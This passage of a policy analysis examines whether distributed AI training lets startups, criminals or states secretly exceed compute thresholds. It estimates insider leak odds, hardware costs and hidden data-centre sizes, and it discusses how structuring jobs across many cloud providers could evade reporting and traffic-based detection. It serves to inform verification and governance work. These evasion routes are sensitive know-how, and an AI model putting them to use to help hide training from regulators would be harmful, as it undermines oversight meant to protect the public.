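| BLOOM, GPU failures | 32,000 to 65,000 | 2.5 to 4.9 days | 26 to 51 minutes | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* |
| OPT, all interruptions | About 8,000 | 15 hours | 7 minutes | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* |
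| Meta's 1,024-GPU job | About 8,000 | 15 hours | 6 minutes | *TrainMover* |

*LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, a cluster close in size to the smaller run's, ran into hardware problems almost every week. This fits the Llama hardware failure rate. The team kept four spare servers, swapped one in whenever a machine failed and restarted from the latest saved copy of the model. A dispersed site would struggle to keep spares, because they would count towards the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The simulated models are also about as large as each site can hold, so a site that lost a chip would probably have to stop until somebody replaced it.

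But each site has few chips, so it rarely fails. At Llama's rate of hardware faults, a site with 16 chips has a fault about every five and a half months. If it waits a week for a repair, it loses about 4 per cent of its computing time, while the other sites keep running. Across 34 sites, there would be about 150 hardware faults in two years. One technician could handle that, even if every fault required a visit.

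An operator with 4,706 sites would have about 28 hardware faults a day. If each technician makes one repair visit per working day and works 220 days a year, the operator would need about 46 technicians. Installation would take more people. Suppose two people need a week to prepare each site and connect its machines. Four people could then set up 34 sites in about four months, but setting up 4,706 sites in half a year would take about 360 people. These working times are invented, and the estimates leave out the work of dealing with landlords, electricians and suppliers.

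So Rahman's argument about the workforce holds for runs with hundreds or thousands of sites. At 10^25 FLOP, perhaps 20 people could do all the work, including the specialists.

### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose a secret run has N insiders, and each has the same small chance p of talking in any year, independently of the others. One insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). The chance of at least one leak is therefore

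P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Doubling the number of insiders has the same effect as doubling the length of the run.

A realistic value for p is hard to find. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three secrets that insiders eventually revealed. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, American public health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis for about 25 years after penicillin became available. The third case was misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, which became public about six years after a scientist there, Frederic Whitehurst, began complaining to his superiors.

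Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and used the number of people involved to calculate p, the yearly chance that any one of them would expose it. The result was about 4 in a million for the NSA, counting all 30,000 employees, and nearly the same for Tuskegee. For the FBI laboratory, with 500 staff, it was about 2.5 in 10,000, some 60 times higher.

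Grimes deliberately counted whole institutions to make the estimates favourable to the people keeping the secret. At the FBI, for instance, only 28 agents worked on the discredited hair analysis, although the problems went wider. If those 28 were the only insiders, an even chance of a leak over six years implies a p of about 0.41 per cent. The next table shows the chance of a leak during a two-year run for three values of p.

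| Insiders | p = 0.0004% (all NSA staff) | p = 0.0245% (500 FBI laboratory staff) | p = 0.41% (28 FBI hair analysts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 5% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 39% | Nearly 100% |

An operator that wants a better than even chance of finishing without a leak could tell up to about 85,000 people at the lowest value, 1,400 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. The formula cannot show whether a large operation would stay secret, because the plausible inputs vary too widely.

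In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so the sample may make insiders look more likely to talk than they are. Hagen also criticises the headcounts, since most employees of a large institution never learn its secrets. Counting them as insiders makes p, the estimated leak rate per insider, too low. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

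Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly a secret. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, argues that the people who exposed these cases were not conspirators. Whitehurst, for instance, found misconduct he had taken no part in. An operator should therefore count colleagues who might discover the secret by accident as well as those it has told.

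A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) also criticized the mathematics, calling the input values "completely unsupportable". Grimes's *Correction* (2016) later fixed the equations for groups whose size changes over time but left the equation for constant groups unchanged. That equation differs slightly from the formula above but gives similar results when p and N are small.

Despite these problems, the model is useful for comparing operations of different sizes. With 20 insiders, the 10^25 run has a 15 per cent chance of a leak over two years at the highest value of p and a 1 per cent chance at the middle value. The 10^26 run might need more than 400 people, and with 400 insiders the chances rise to 96 and 18 per cent. Some of the installers might not know what the machines were for, which would reduce the number of insiders. But a technician who has worked at several sites would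 still have information useful to a treaty inspector.

### Leaks that did not end the secret

A secret project can survive leaks, which the formula does not allow for. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several clergymen preached sermons that mentioned the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The project survived because security officers followed up leaks and because most people who heard a fragment could not interpret it. Its official history puts more weight on patriotism and loyalty to soldiers than on the threat of punishment.

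If only a fraction q of leaks lead to exposure, p × q replaces p in the formula. With q at one in ten, the 400-person operation's chance of exposure at the highest value of p falls from 96 per cent to 28. The value of q depends on who hears the leak and whether they can check it. Hagen gives examples of people who claimed to have taken part in political assassinations but didn't convince the authorities, partly because old confessions are hard to check. But if an informer gives an address where unregistered chips are running, an inspector can check it the same day.

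All three of Grimes's secrets also lasted longer than the two years a run would need. However, he chose well-known scandals, and including secrets that came out within weeks would have made secrecy look harder to keep. *Secret Innovation* lists satellites, lithium-iodine batteries and the internet among the ideas that small, secretive teams in national security agencies first developed. These teams had legal protection and official funding, which a private evader would lack.

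States can also lower p. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data. It also watched staff for unusual behaviour and carried out independent audits, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Private operators could copy some of these measures, but they could not lawfully threaten an informer with prison, and rewards for whistleblowers would raise p.

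Recruiting also risks exposing the project. Scher expects criminal penalties to cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, an estimate he calls speculative. If the same share of researchers were willing to join a secret project, an operator who needed ten specialists would have to approach between 100 and 1,000. Each person who refused would know that somebody was recruiting and would have nothing to gain by keeping quiet. A careful recruiter would approach likely sympathisers first, but even a few refusals could double the number of leads available to outsiders. Developers do not face this problem under present laws, because training a large model is legal and they can advertise for engineers.

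### Where talent runs out before money

The next table compares the supply of specialists with the budgets assumed earlier. It separates startups from wealthy individuals because an AI startup already employs the people it needs.

| Actor class | Access to specialists | What runs out first in a secret dispersed run |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals (OC1 and OC2) | May have the skill themselves | Money |
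| Organised groups (OC3) | None assumed | Money, with talent close behind |
| AI startups | Already employed | Money for the largest runs; staff may talk before then |
| Wealthy individuals | Must recruit | Talent |
| Open training collectives | A small, experienced core | Hardware; they recruit in public, so secrecy is not an option |
| Large AI firms | Many | Neither, but many employees could inform on them |
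| Ordinary state programmes (OC4) | Depends on the country's AI industry | Talent if there is no such industry; otherwise money |
| Top-priority state programmes (OC5) | Can assign the country's best | Money at 10^26 FLOP on RAND's budget |

For actors at the bottom of the scale, a small budget also limits how many skilled people they can hire. At the wages assumed earlier, five specialists would cost twice an organised group's whole budget over two years, so even a group that obtained the hardware could not afford the people to use it.

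Where large training runs are illegal, a wealthy individual is limited more by talent than by money. Someone with $100 million can offer very high salaries, but has to find specialists who will break the law for a stranger, and anyone who is suspicious can report the offer. An ordinary state programme has the same shortage of specialists if its country has no AI companies, although it can offer recruits legal protection. If the country has AI companies, the government can assign their engineers to the programme, and the programme's $10 million budget becomes the limit.

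Dispersal may make a top-priority programme harder to keep secret. Rahman notes that a small team could in principle train a model inside one secure facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that the authorities could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. A government that can guard one such building would need to trust far fewer people than one that sends installers to thousands of sites.

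## What does distributed training change for the weakest and the strongest actors?

Distributed training changes little for the weakest or the strongest actors. Individuals cannot afford enough computation to need a second site, and a powerful state can probably hide a single site large enough to exceed any of the thresholds. There are two partial exceptions. An organised group with about twice the budget assumed so far could exceed the treaty draft's ban threshold by adding a second site, although it would gain very little. A state could gain much more from distributed training if foreign satellites and inspectors could find its larger sites.

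### What $1,000 and $10,000 buy

RAND's budgets for individuals are $1,000 (OC1) and $10,000 (OC2). Neither would buy an H100, which costs about $25,000 in Rahman's estimates, so an individual would have to rent. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from the data company Silicon Data, put the rent of an H100 at close to $3 an hour in August. The upper end is $4.50, which Asianet Newsable reported for Nebius. The table uses both prices and assumes, like the earlier cost estimates, that a chip performs 2.85 × 10^18 operations an hour.

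| Budget | Rent per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Operations | Increase needed to reach 10^22 (treaty approval) | To reach 10^24 (treaty ban) | To reach 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $4.50 | 222 | 6.3 × 10^20 | 16 times | 1,600 times | 16,000 times |
| $1,000 | $3 | 333 | 9.5 × 10^20 | 11 times | 1,050 times | 10,500 times |
| $10,000 | $4.50 | 2,222 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1.6 times | 160 times | 1,600 times |
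| $10,000 | $3 | 3,333 | 9.5 × 10^21 | 1.05 times | 105 times | 1,050 times |

California's threshold is ten times as high as Europe's. Only the treaty draft's lowest limit, above which a run needs inspectors' approval, is close to an individual's budget. In January, when renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour, $10,000 would have bought about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, enough to exceed that limit. Long contracts are cheaper, but an individual can't afford one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a rate of $2.35 an hour for one-year contracts in March, or about $20,600 to rent a single chip for the year.

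At $3 per GPU-hour, renting one server with eight H100s would use up the individual's $10,000 in 17 days. Splitting the work between two servers in different cities would not buy more computation, and some of it would be wasted. An individual therefore fails the counterfactual test, because they could not get past the ban with or without distributed training.

Better training methods are a more serious concern. If they keep becoming three times as efficient each year and rental prices stay the same, in a little over four years $10,000 will be enough to train a model that takes 10^24 operations today. But that training would run on one rented server, so the concern would exist even without distributed training.

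### One unregistered site, then a second

An organised group with $1 million (OC3) could buy the largest cluster that the treaty draft leaves unregistered, which is 16 H100s. Rahman multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of the servers and by 1.23 to cover the equipment that links them:

16 × $25,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $807,000

Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of 3.168 × 10^16 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, as in the earlier cost estimates, one site would perform this many operations in 740 days (6.39 × 10^7 seconds):

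3.168 × 10^16 × 0.40 × 6.39 × 10^7 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 operations

This is about a fifth below the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and the group reaches it without distributed training. Limited memory would not reduce the model's quality either. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model for this much computation has about 82 billion parameters, and Rahman estimates that such a site can train one with about 91 billion.

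A second site doubles the hardware cost to $1.6 million and the computation to 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Splitting the training between sites loses some efficiency, so this is equivalent to 1.3 × 10^24 operations at a single site. The group has exceeded the ban's threshold, but it has paid twice as much for 60 per cent more useful computation. It could also have exceeded the threshold by running the first site for another six months. If methods improved by 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes under a treaty, the group could get the same 60 per cent gain by waiting about 14 months.

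The $1 million budget wouldn't cover the second site anyway, since buying the first leaves only about $190,000. Renting might not work either. SemiAnalysis reports that when it looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked were completely sold out.

A group with $1.6 million that was willing to break the treaty could put all 32 chips in one room. This would avoid the computation that distributed training wastes, and the room would hardly be more conspicuous than two smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that even 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. They draw about 100 kilowatts, similar to a medium-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions.

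Using two sites has a legal advantage because each could pass as lawful on its own, whereas 32 linked chips in one room would be an obvious violation. This may matter to a group that fears prosecution, but the group would have to keep both sites secret throughout the run.

Distributed training therefore gives an organised group a new capability only if the group has about $2 million, wants to pass 10^24 operations within two years, and insists on keeping every site under the limit. Even then, the group would fall far short of the European threshold, which would take $31 million of dispersed hardware to reach.

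### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

A criminal who wants an AI model to help with cyberattacks has little reason to train one from scratch. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models and fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples).

Fine-tuning a finished model costs far less than training one from scratch. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $500,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Training a finished model of that size on another 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, takes 6 × 72 billion × 100 million operations, or 4.3 × 10^19. That is 15 chip-hours, or about $45. Fine-tuning often uses chips less efficiently, and a developer might need ten attempts, but the total would still be around a thousandth of the cost of the original training.

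Recent results suggest that small amounts of computation can make a large difference. The best AI agent in PostTrainBench roughly tripled a small model's average score in ten hours on one H100, which would cost about $30 to rent. INTELLECT-2, in 2025, also started from an existing model. Both projects show that a person with a modest budget can change what a model is good at, but they are only indirect evidence that someone could create a dangerous capability this cheaply, because neither was trying to.

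A stolen model would serve the same purpose. RAND wrote in 2024 that anyone with a model's weights could misuse it with no restrictions or monitoring. They would need only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which they might infer from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

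The treaty draft addresses this with a separate ban on fine-tuning that uses more than 10^23 operations. Renting that much computation would cost about $105,000, so an individual with $10,000 could fine-tune a model and stay well below the limit. An organised group could reach it in about three months with 16 H100s at one unregistered site. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four treaty proposals that set compute thresholds, and only this draft has a numerical limit for training after pretraining. Another of the four would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

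Fine-tuning is not always enough, because it works best when the original model already has most of the relevant knowledge. A group that wanted a capability well beyond any published model would have to steal a better model or pretrain its own. Distributed training could in principle help with pretraining, but a group with $1 million probably could not afford nearly enough computation to produce a model better than the best published ones.

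### Large firms: rich and closely watched

A large AI firm could pay for any of Rahman's simulated runs, but its chips are easier to trace than anyone else's. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, even counting all their sites together, so a government could follow their chip purchases. To reach 10^26 operations from small unregistered sites, a firm would have to remove about 75,000 chips from its own records. It would be much easier to leave the chips in a declared data centre and lie about what they were computing. If inspectors could catch that lie, they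 would probably also notice the missing chips. Distributed training therefore doesn't help a large firm evade either kind of authority.

Many firms will train models across several sites for reasons unrelated to evasion. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* plans a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, which needs more power than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. It divides the work among 23 sites in the eastern half of the country, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites exchange data at every training step, which avoids the quality loss from infrequent updates, but each link has to carry 6 petabits per second, 60 million times the speed of the connections in Rahman's main scenarios.

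Epoch AI estimates that the 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and the switches would cost $410 million, adding less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The advantage is easier access to electricity, since utilities are reluctant to promise several gigawatts to one customer in one place, and American requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power, because it is simpler to manage.

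This plan would not hide the training. Its smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, about 30 times the level at which satellites start to identify data centres reliably, and the firm would need permits to lay fibre across several states. Inspectors should worry about a firm that uses many tiny sites when it could have used a few large ones.

### A state that can guard one building

How much a state gains from spreading training across sites depends on the largest single site it can keep hidden. The next table shows how long one site would take to reach each training total, assuming H100s running at the same speed as in the calculations above.

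| H100s at one site | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 35 hours | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 15 days | 5 months |

An ordinary state programme (OC4) with $10 million could buy about 200 H100s and the equipment around them. In one building, these would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in a year, five times the treaty's limit. If the programme spent the same money on dispersed sites, it would need two years to do as much. It could not reach 10^25 operations within a year either way, since that would take about $20 million of hardware even at one site. Dispersal would therefore only slow an ordinary programme down,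 unless a search could find a single building with 200 chips, which no published method comes close to doing.

Real states may have much more to spend than RAND's $10 million. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. At open-market prices, $400 million would buy about 8,000 H100s, if North Korea could obtain them despite export controls.

A top-priority programme (OC5) has government powers to protect it as well as a bigger budget. A government could risk a public breach of the treaty for the few projects it values most, by delaying inspectors or keeping them out of a military base, though it might not do so for an ordinary programme. It can also refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over, and it controls the electricity records that would show an unusual load. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests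 that a state may be able to generate substantial power covertly. The government can also imprison staff who talk, and Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to have little effect on state projects because the organisers cannot easily reach insiders abroad.

These powers are most useful when there is one place to protect. A state that managed to hide 10,000 H100s at one site could reach 10^26 operations in five months with about $500 million of hardware. Rahman's dispersed run of the same size would cost $3.8 billion, take two years, and use 4,706 sites, any of which a foreign intelligence service could notice.

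The supply of chips does not rule out such a hidden site. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists.

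*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that only a well-resourced state willing to accept high costs and long delays could feasibly hide a large training run on the seabed, and that sites on land are a more likely choice.

### When a large site would give the state away

A state might spread training across small sites because a large data centre is hard to hide. The argument so far has assumed that a state can hide one, and this is its weakest assumption. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres need cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building, whereas a 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel.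 Only about 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world are above 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence service to examine individually.

Under a strict treaty, a state might be unable to hide 10,000 chips in one place but able to hide ten sites with 1,000 each. Those ten sites would be far more efficient than Rahman's thousands of tiny ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has more than 60 times the memory of one with 16, so the state would not have to train an undersized model. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, training with ten copies of the model takes about 1.6 times as much computation as training with one, so the run to 10^26 operations would take seven and a half months instead of five.

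Transformer's article argued that a secret operator would need to lay large amounts of fibre between its sites, and that this construction would be easy to track. That objection was reasonable when the largest model trained with these methods had 10 billion parameters, but it is weaker now that Covenant-72B has shown that much slower connections can work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors looking for undeclared clusters would struggle to find well-hidden data centres or training spread over many small ones.

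Whether the state should disperse its training depends on how much harder small sites are to find than one large site. Ten sites running 1.6 times as long create about 16 times as many opportunities for discovery. If finding any one site would expose the whole run, dispersal makes the state safer only if a small site is at most one-sixteenth as likely to be found in a given month as the large one.

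Suppose that searchers have a 30 per cent chance each month of finding the large site and a 0.5 per cent chance of finding each small one. The state's chance of finishing undiscovered is 18 per cent with one large site and 69 per cent with ten small ones, so distributed training moves it from unable to able to evade detection. Now suppose that the state can shield the large site well enough to cut the monthly risk to 2 per cent. Its chance of finishing undiscovered there is 91 per cent, and dispersing the chips would lower that to 69 per cent. These monthly risks are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence services can supply real ones.

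Newer training methods can also keep a run going after a site is lost. This would matter to a state that expected a rival to sabotage or bomb any data centre it found. Teague and colleagues point out that attempts to deter a country from developing AI depend on being able to locate its computing power.

But the searches would have to improve a lot before a state needed to spread training across several sites to exceed the thresholds now under discussion. If satellites found every site above 10 megawatts and nothing smaller, a state could keep 5,000 H100s in one building and reach 10^26 operations in about ten months. If they found every site with 1,000 chips or more, a site just under that size could still pass the treaty's ban threshold in a little over two weeks and the European threshold in about five months. The state would have to choose between waiting four years and linking several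 sites only if it wanted to reach 10^26.

A treaty also reduces the computation that a cheating state needs. If everyone else stops at 10^24 operations, a hidden site with 1,000 chips can do ten times as much in five months, which might be all the lead the state wants. Without a treaty, a state that hopes to keep up with the largest companies needs far more than 10^26 operations, but it can build a large data centre openly. Dispersal is therefore most valuable to a top-priority programme that faces very thorough searches and still wants to train a model with at least a hundred times the legal limit of computation.

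## Can a startup or a wealthy individual train above the thresholds unseen?

A startup or a wealthy individual can afford a training run above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under present laws, they could do the run on one rented cluster and not report it, so distributed training adds little. Distributed training could matter under two kinds of oversight that no government has yet adopted. In the first, cloud companies would have to check anyone who rented a large cluster but would not compare their records. In the second, a treaty would limit the size of unregistered clusters, although a private company would struggle to keep a violation secret for long enough.

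### What young AI companies can pay for

By mid-2025, the best-known startups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million in venture capital, according to Kryś and colleagues. Nous Research had raised $50 million and Gensyn $43 million. Either sum would cover the $31 million of dispersed hardware needed for 10^25 FLOP. Prime Intellect and Flower Labs had each raised $20 million, too little for that hardware but enough to rent the same amount of computation in one cluster. Pluralis, with $7.6 million, could have bought the equipment for a dispersed run of DeepSeek-V3's size, leaving only $1.3 million for wages and everything else.

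Other young companies are much richer. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in April 2025 before it had a product. Renting enough chips for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, a twentieth of that sum. Most startups can't afford a final training run at that price, particularly since they also have to pay for staff and failed experiments. Actors in this class can therefore often pass the European threshold but seldom the Californian one.

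More startups will be able to pass a fixed threshold as prices fall. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, but renting H100s for the same number of operations would now cost about $22 million. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it, so more of them have a reason to acquire it as the cost falls. But startups usually train models to sell them, and having to keep a model secret would remove much of its value.

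*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) points out that only a handful of companies can afford to build and maintain the infrastructure for frontier training, so other developers generally rent chips in the cloud. A startup's cloud provider is therefore likely to be the first outsider able to notice its training run.

### Rich companies with few sales

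California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which are developers above its 10^26 FLOP threshold whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. Smaller developers above the threshold are exempt from these duties but must still publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.

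Investment does not count as revenue, so a company could raise $2 billion, spend $100 million of it on a training run above the threshold, and still legally be a small developer because it had sold almost nothing. Its model might be as dangerous as one from a company with large sales.

This results from the law's design. Calling it evasion would be misleading, because the company hides nothing and still owes the lighter duties. The test spares young companies some paperwork, but it treats sales as a sign of which developers need the most scrutiny. A company that delayed its sales to stay under $500 million would be exploiting the test legally, but this would be an expensive way to avoid publishing a document. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a large company to avoid the heavier duties by training in a small subsidiary. It could also subject a billionaire's AI project to those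 duties if the billionaire also controls a business with large sales.

A test based on spending would treat these companies differently. Later versions of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of $100 million, as Hyperdimensional describes. The bill would have covered a rich company with no sales, but whether it covered a particular run would have depended on the price of chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $104 million if chips rent for $2.95 an hour, which is above the cost threshold, but $96 million at $2.74 an hour, which is below it.

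The European threshold has no revenue test, so a startup with no customers can reach it by spending $10 million to $16 million on rented chips.

Distributed training doesn't help a company with a revenue test, because splitting a run between sites leaves its revenue unchanged.

### Fifty-eight small jobs

Compute structuring matters if a law requires cloud companies to report large customers. The standard example is BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022 that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that a developer could in theory present this as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. At $3 per chip-hour, each job would cost about $10,500, so a reporting limit low enough to catch one would also catch many small businesses and university laboratories.

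The developer could run the jobs one after another, training for a while with one cloud company, then saving the weights and continuing with the next. With 100 H100s, each job would take about 35 hours and the whole run 85 days. This wastes hardly any computation and doesn't need distributed training, because only one cluster is working at a time. Seferis and Fist call this the most straightforward and economically feasible form of structuring.

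Running the jobs in parallel is harder. Each cloud company would hold a copy of the model, and the copies would have to exchange updates. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, training with 58 copies takes about 2.2 times as much computation as training with one. The developer would need about 155 jobs of 10^22 FLOP, rather than 58, to produce an equally good model. The published figure of 58 is a minimum for jobs run in sequence.

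If the reporting limit applies to the size of each cluster, a developer can evade it by running parallel jobs, which use many chips at once without requiring a large cluster from any one provider. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication methods make this much more feasible. Ordinary data-parallel training would need extremely fast links between rival companies' data centres, and asking for those would attract attention.

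In 2024, Hyperdimensional doubted that anyone could split a training run across data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Projects such as INTELLECT-1 and Node-0 have since trained small models on machines from many owners, and Rahman cites experiments that mixed hardware without making the model worse. Nobody has published a run of 10^25 FLOP across several commercial clouds, so it is still doubtful that this would work at that scale.

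A startup could manage the cost of dividing a training run among cloud companies. Suppose it uses ten companies and wants a model as good as one trained with 10^25 FLOP at a single site. Training ten copies of the model, one at each company, takes about 1.6 times as much computation, which raises the rent from about $10.5 million to $16.5 million. Each company would supply about 250 H100s for three months. These clusters are large enough to hold a model of the ideal size, so the startup would get a better model than it could from the $31 million of hardware in unregistered 16-chip sites.

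Finding the chips might be harder than paying for them. A startup would need about 250 chips from each of ten suppliers at the same time, but half the suppliers SemiAnalysis asked could not provide even 64.

### What a cloud company knows about its customers

"Know your customer" rules require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require something similar of cloud companies. The government would set a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjust it as training methods changed. Above the threshold, companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to develop the expertise to run the scheme and to seek matching rules abroad.

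A cloud company could do much of this with information it already has. It knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can measure power use and network traffic. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, as Ansari describes it, the company would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached the threshold. It would not need to read the customer's code or data. Identity checks would cover the customer's ultimate owners, which should make it harder for one developer to pose as several unrelated businesses.

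Software can also help to recognise AI training. In tests that Ansari cites, it did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to fool it, and it becomes less accurate when a run is divided between companies.

In the United States, cloud companies have no binding obligation to verify their customers or share information about them with the government, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. They probably know something about their largest customers, but only informally. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would treat remote use of chips as an export. If it passed and the Commerce Department issued rules under it, cloud companies would have to verify that their customers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This would help stop restricted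 foreign companies from renting chips, but it wouldn't reveal that an American startup had passed 10^25 FLOP.

A cloud provider that checks its customers carefully might still miss a training run split across several providers, because each would see only a customer of moderate size. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, considers a run spread across one provider's data centres relatively easy to detect, because that provider can see all of them. The paper argues that a well-chosen threshold would force an evader to use more than ten providers, and that the number would rise as frontier models grew.

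Using ten suppliers may not be conspicuous. Copenhagen Economics (2025), a consultancy, counted more than 100 suppliers of computing power for generative AI and found that buyers often use several clouds or combine them with their own machines. Having accounts with three or four companies is therefore no evidence of evasion. A startup renting 250 chips from each of ten suppliers would be more unusual, but only someone who could see all ten accounts would know.

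### Could shared records expose a divided run?

Seferis and Fist are optimistic about detection if cloud companies check identities and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. They propose software that would first flag a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a set limit. The software would then add up a customer's flagged jobs across all the companies, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging data. If the combined total or speed is too high, an inspector would investigate.

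Seferis and Fist suggest flagging individual jobs at 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26. The same ratio applied to the European threshold of 10^25 would flag jobs at 10^23, which cost about $105,000 in rented compute. To keep every job below that limit, a developer would need about 300 parallel jobs, allowing for the efficiency lost by training so many copies. A job below the limit could still be flagged for its speed or bandwidth. The developer could try to disguise the jobs, but Seferis and Fist point out that this can only add activity. The computation needed for training would still show up in the records.

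This makes a good case against jobs in sequence. The case against parallel jobs is weaker, for two reasons.

The proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training. That may be true if one company hosts the whole run, but a startup that divides the work needs only suppliers with a few hundred chips each. The records would therefore have to cover many of the 100 or more companies that Copenhagen Economics counted, including some in other countries. Seferis and Fist themselves see international coordination as the main difficulty, and acknowledge that companies share only some of this information.

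The proposal also depends on recognising that the jobs are exchanging data. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a large and regular exchange. Covenant-72B has since been trained with about 4,400 times less traffic than exchanging full updates at every step would require. Over 150,000 steps, two of its sites would each send the other about 10 terabytes, compared with 43,000 terabytes under ordinary training. A detection limit set at a thousandth of ordinary training traffic would miss this. A limit of one ten-thousandth would catch it, but might also catch businesses that were only copying their files to a second data centre.

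Kryś and colleagues are also less optimistic about detecting a run from the regularity of its exchanges. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the interval. Shared records would still make a divided run much riskier, because inspectors could ask why one startup had rented 2,500 chips from ten suppliers. Inspectors would need only names and chip-hours to ask this, so the startup couldn't avoid the question by compressing its updates. Record sharing would fail mainly if the startup could rent under several identities or use suppliers that didn't take part.

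GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends that the US government also monitor computing below the reporting threshold, partly to spot developers who divide a training run to stay under it (structuring). A list of customers above the threshold would not include a developer who did this successfully.

### Investors, staff and customers

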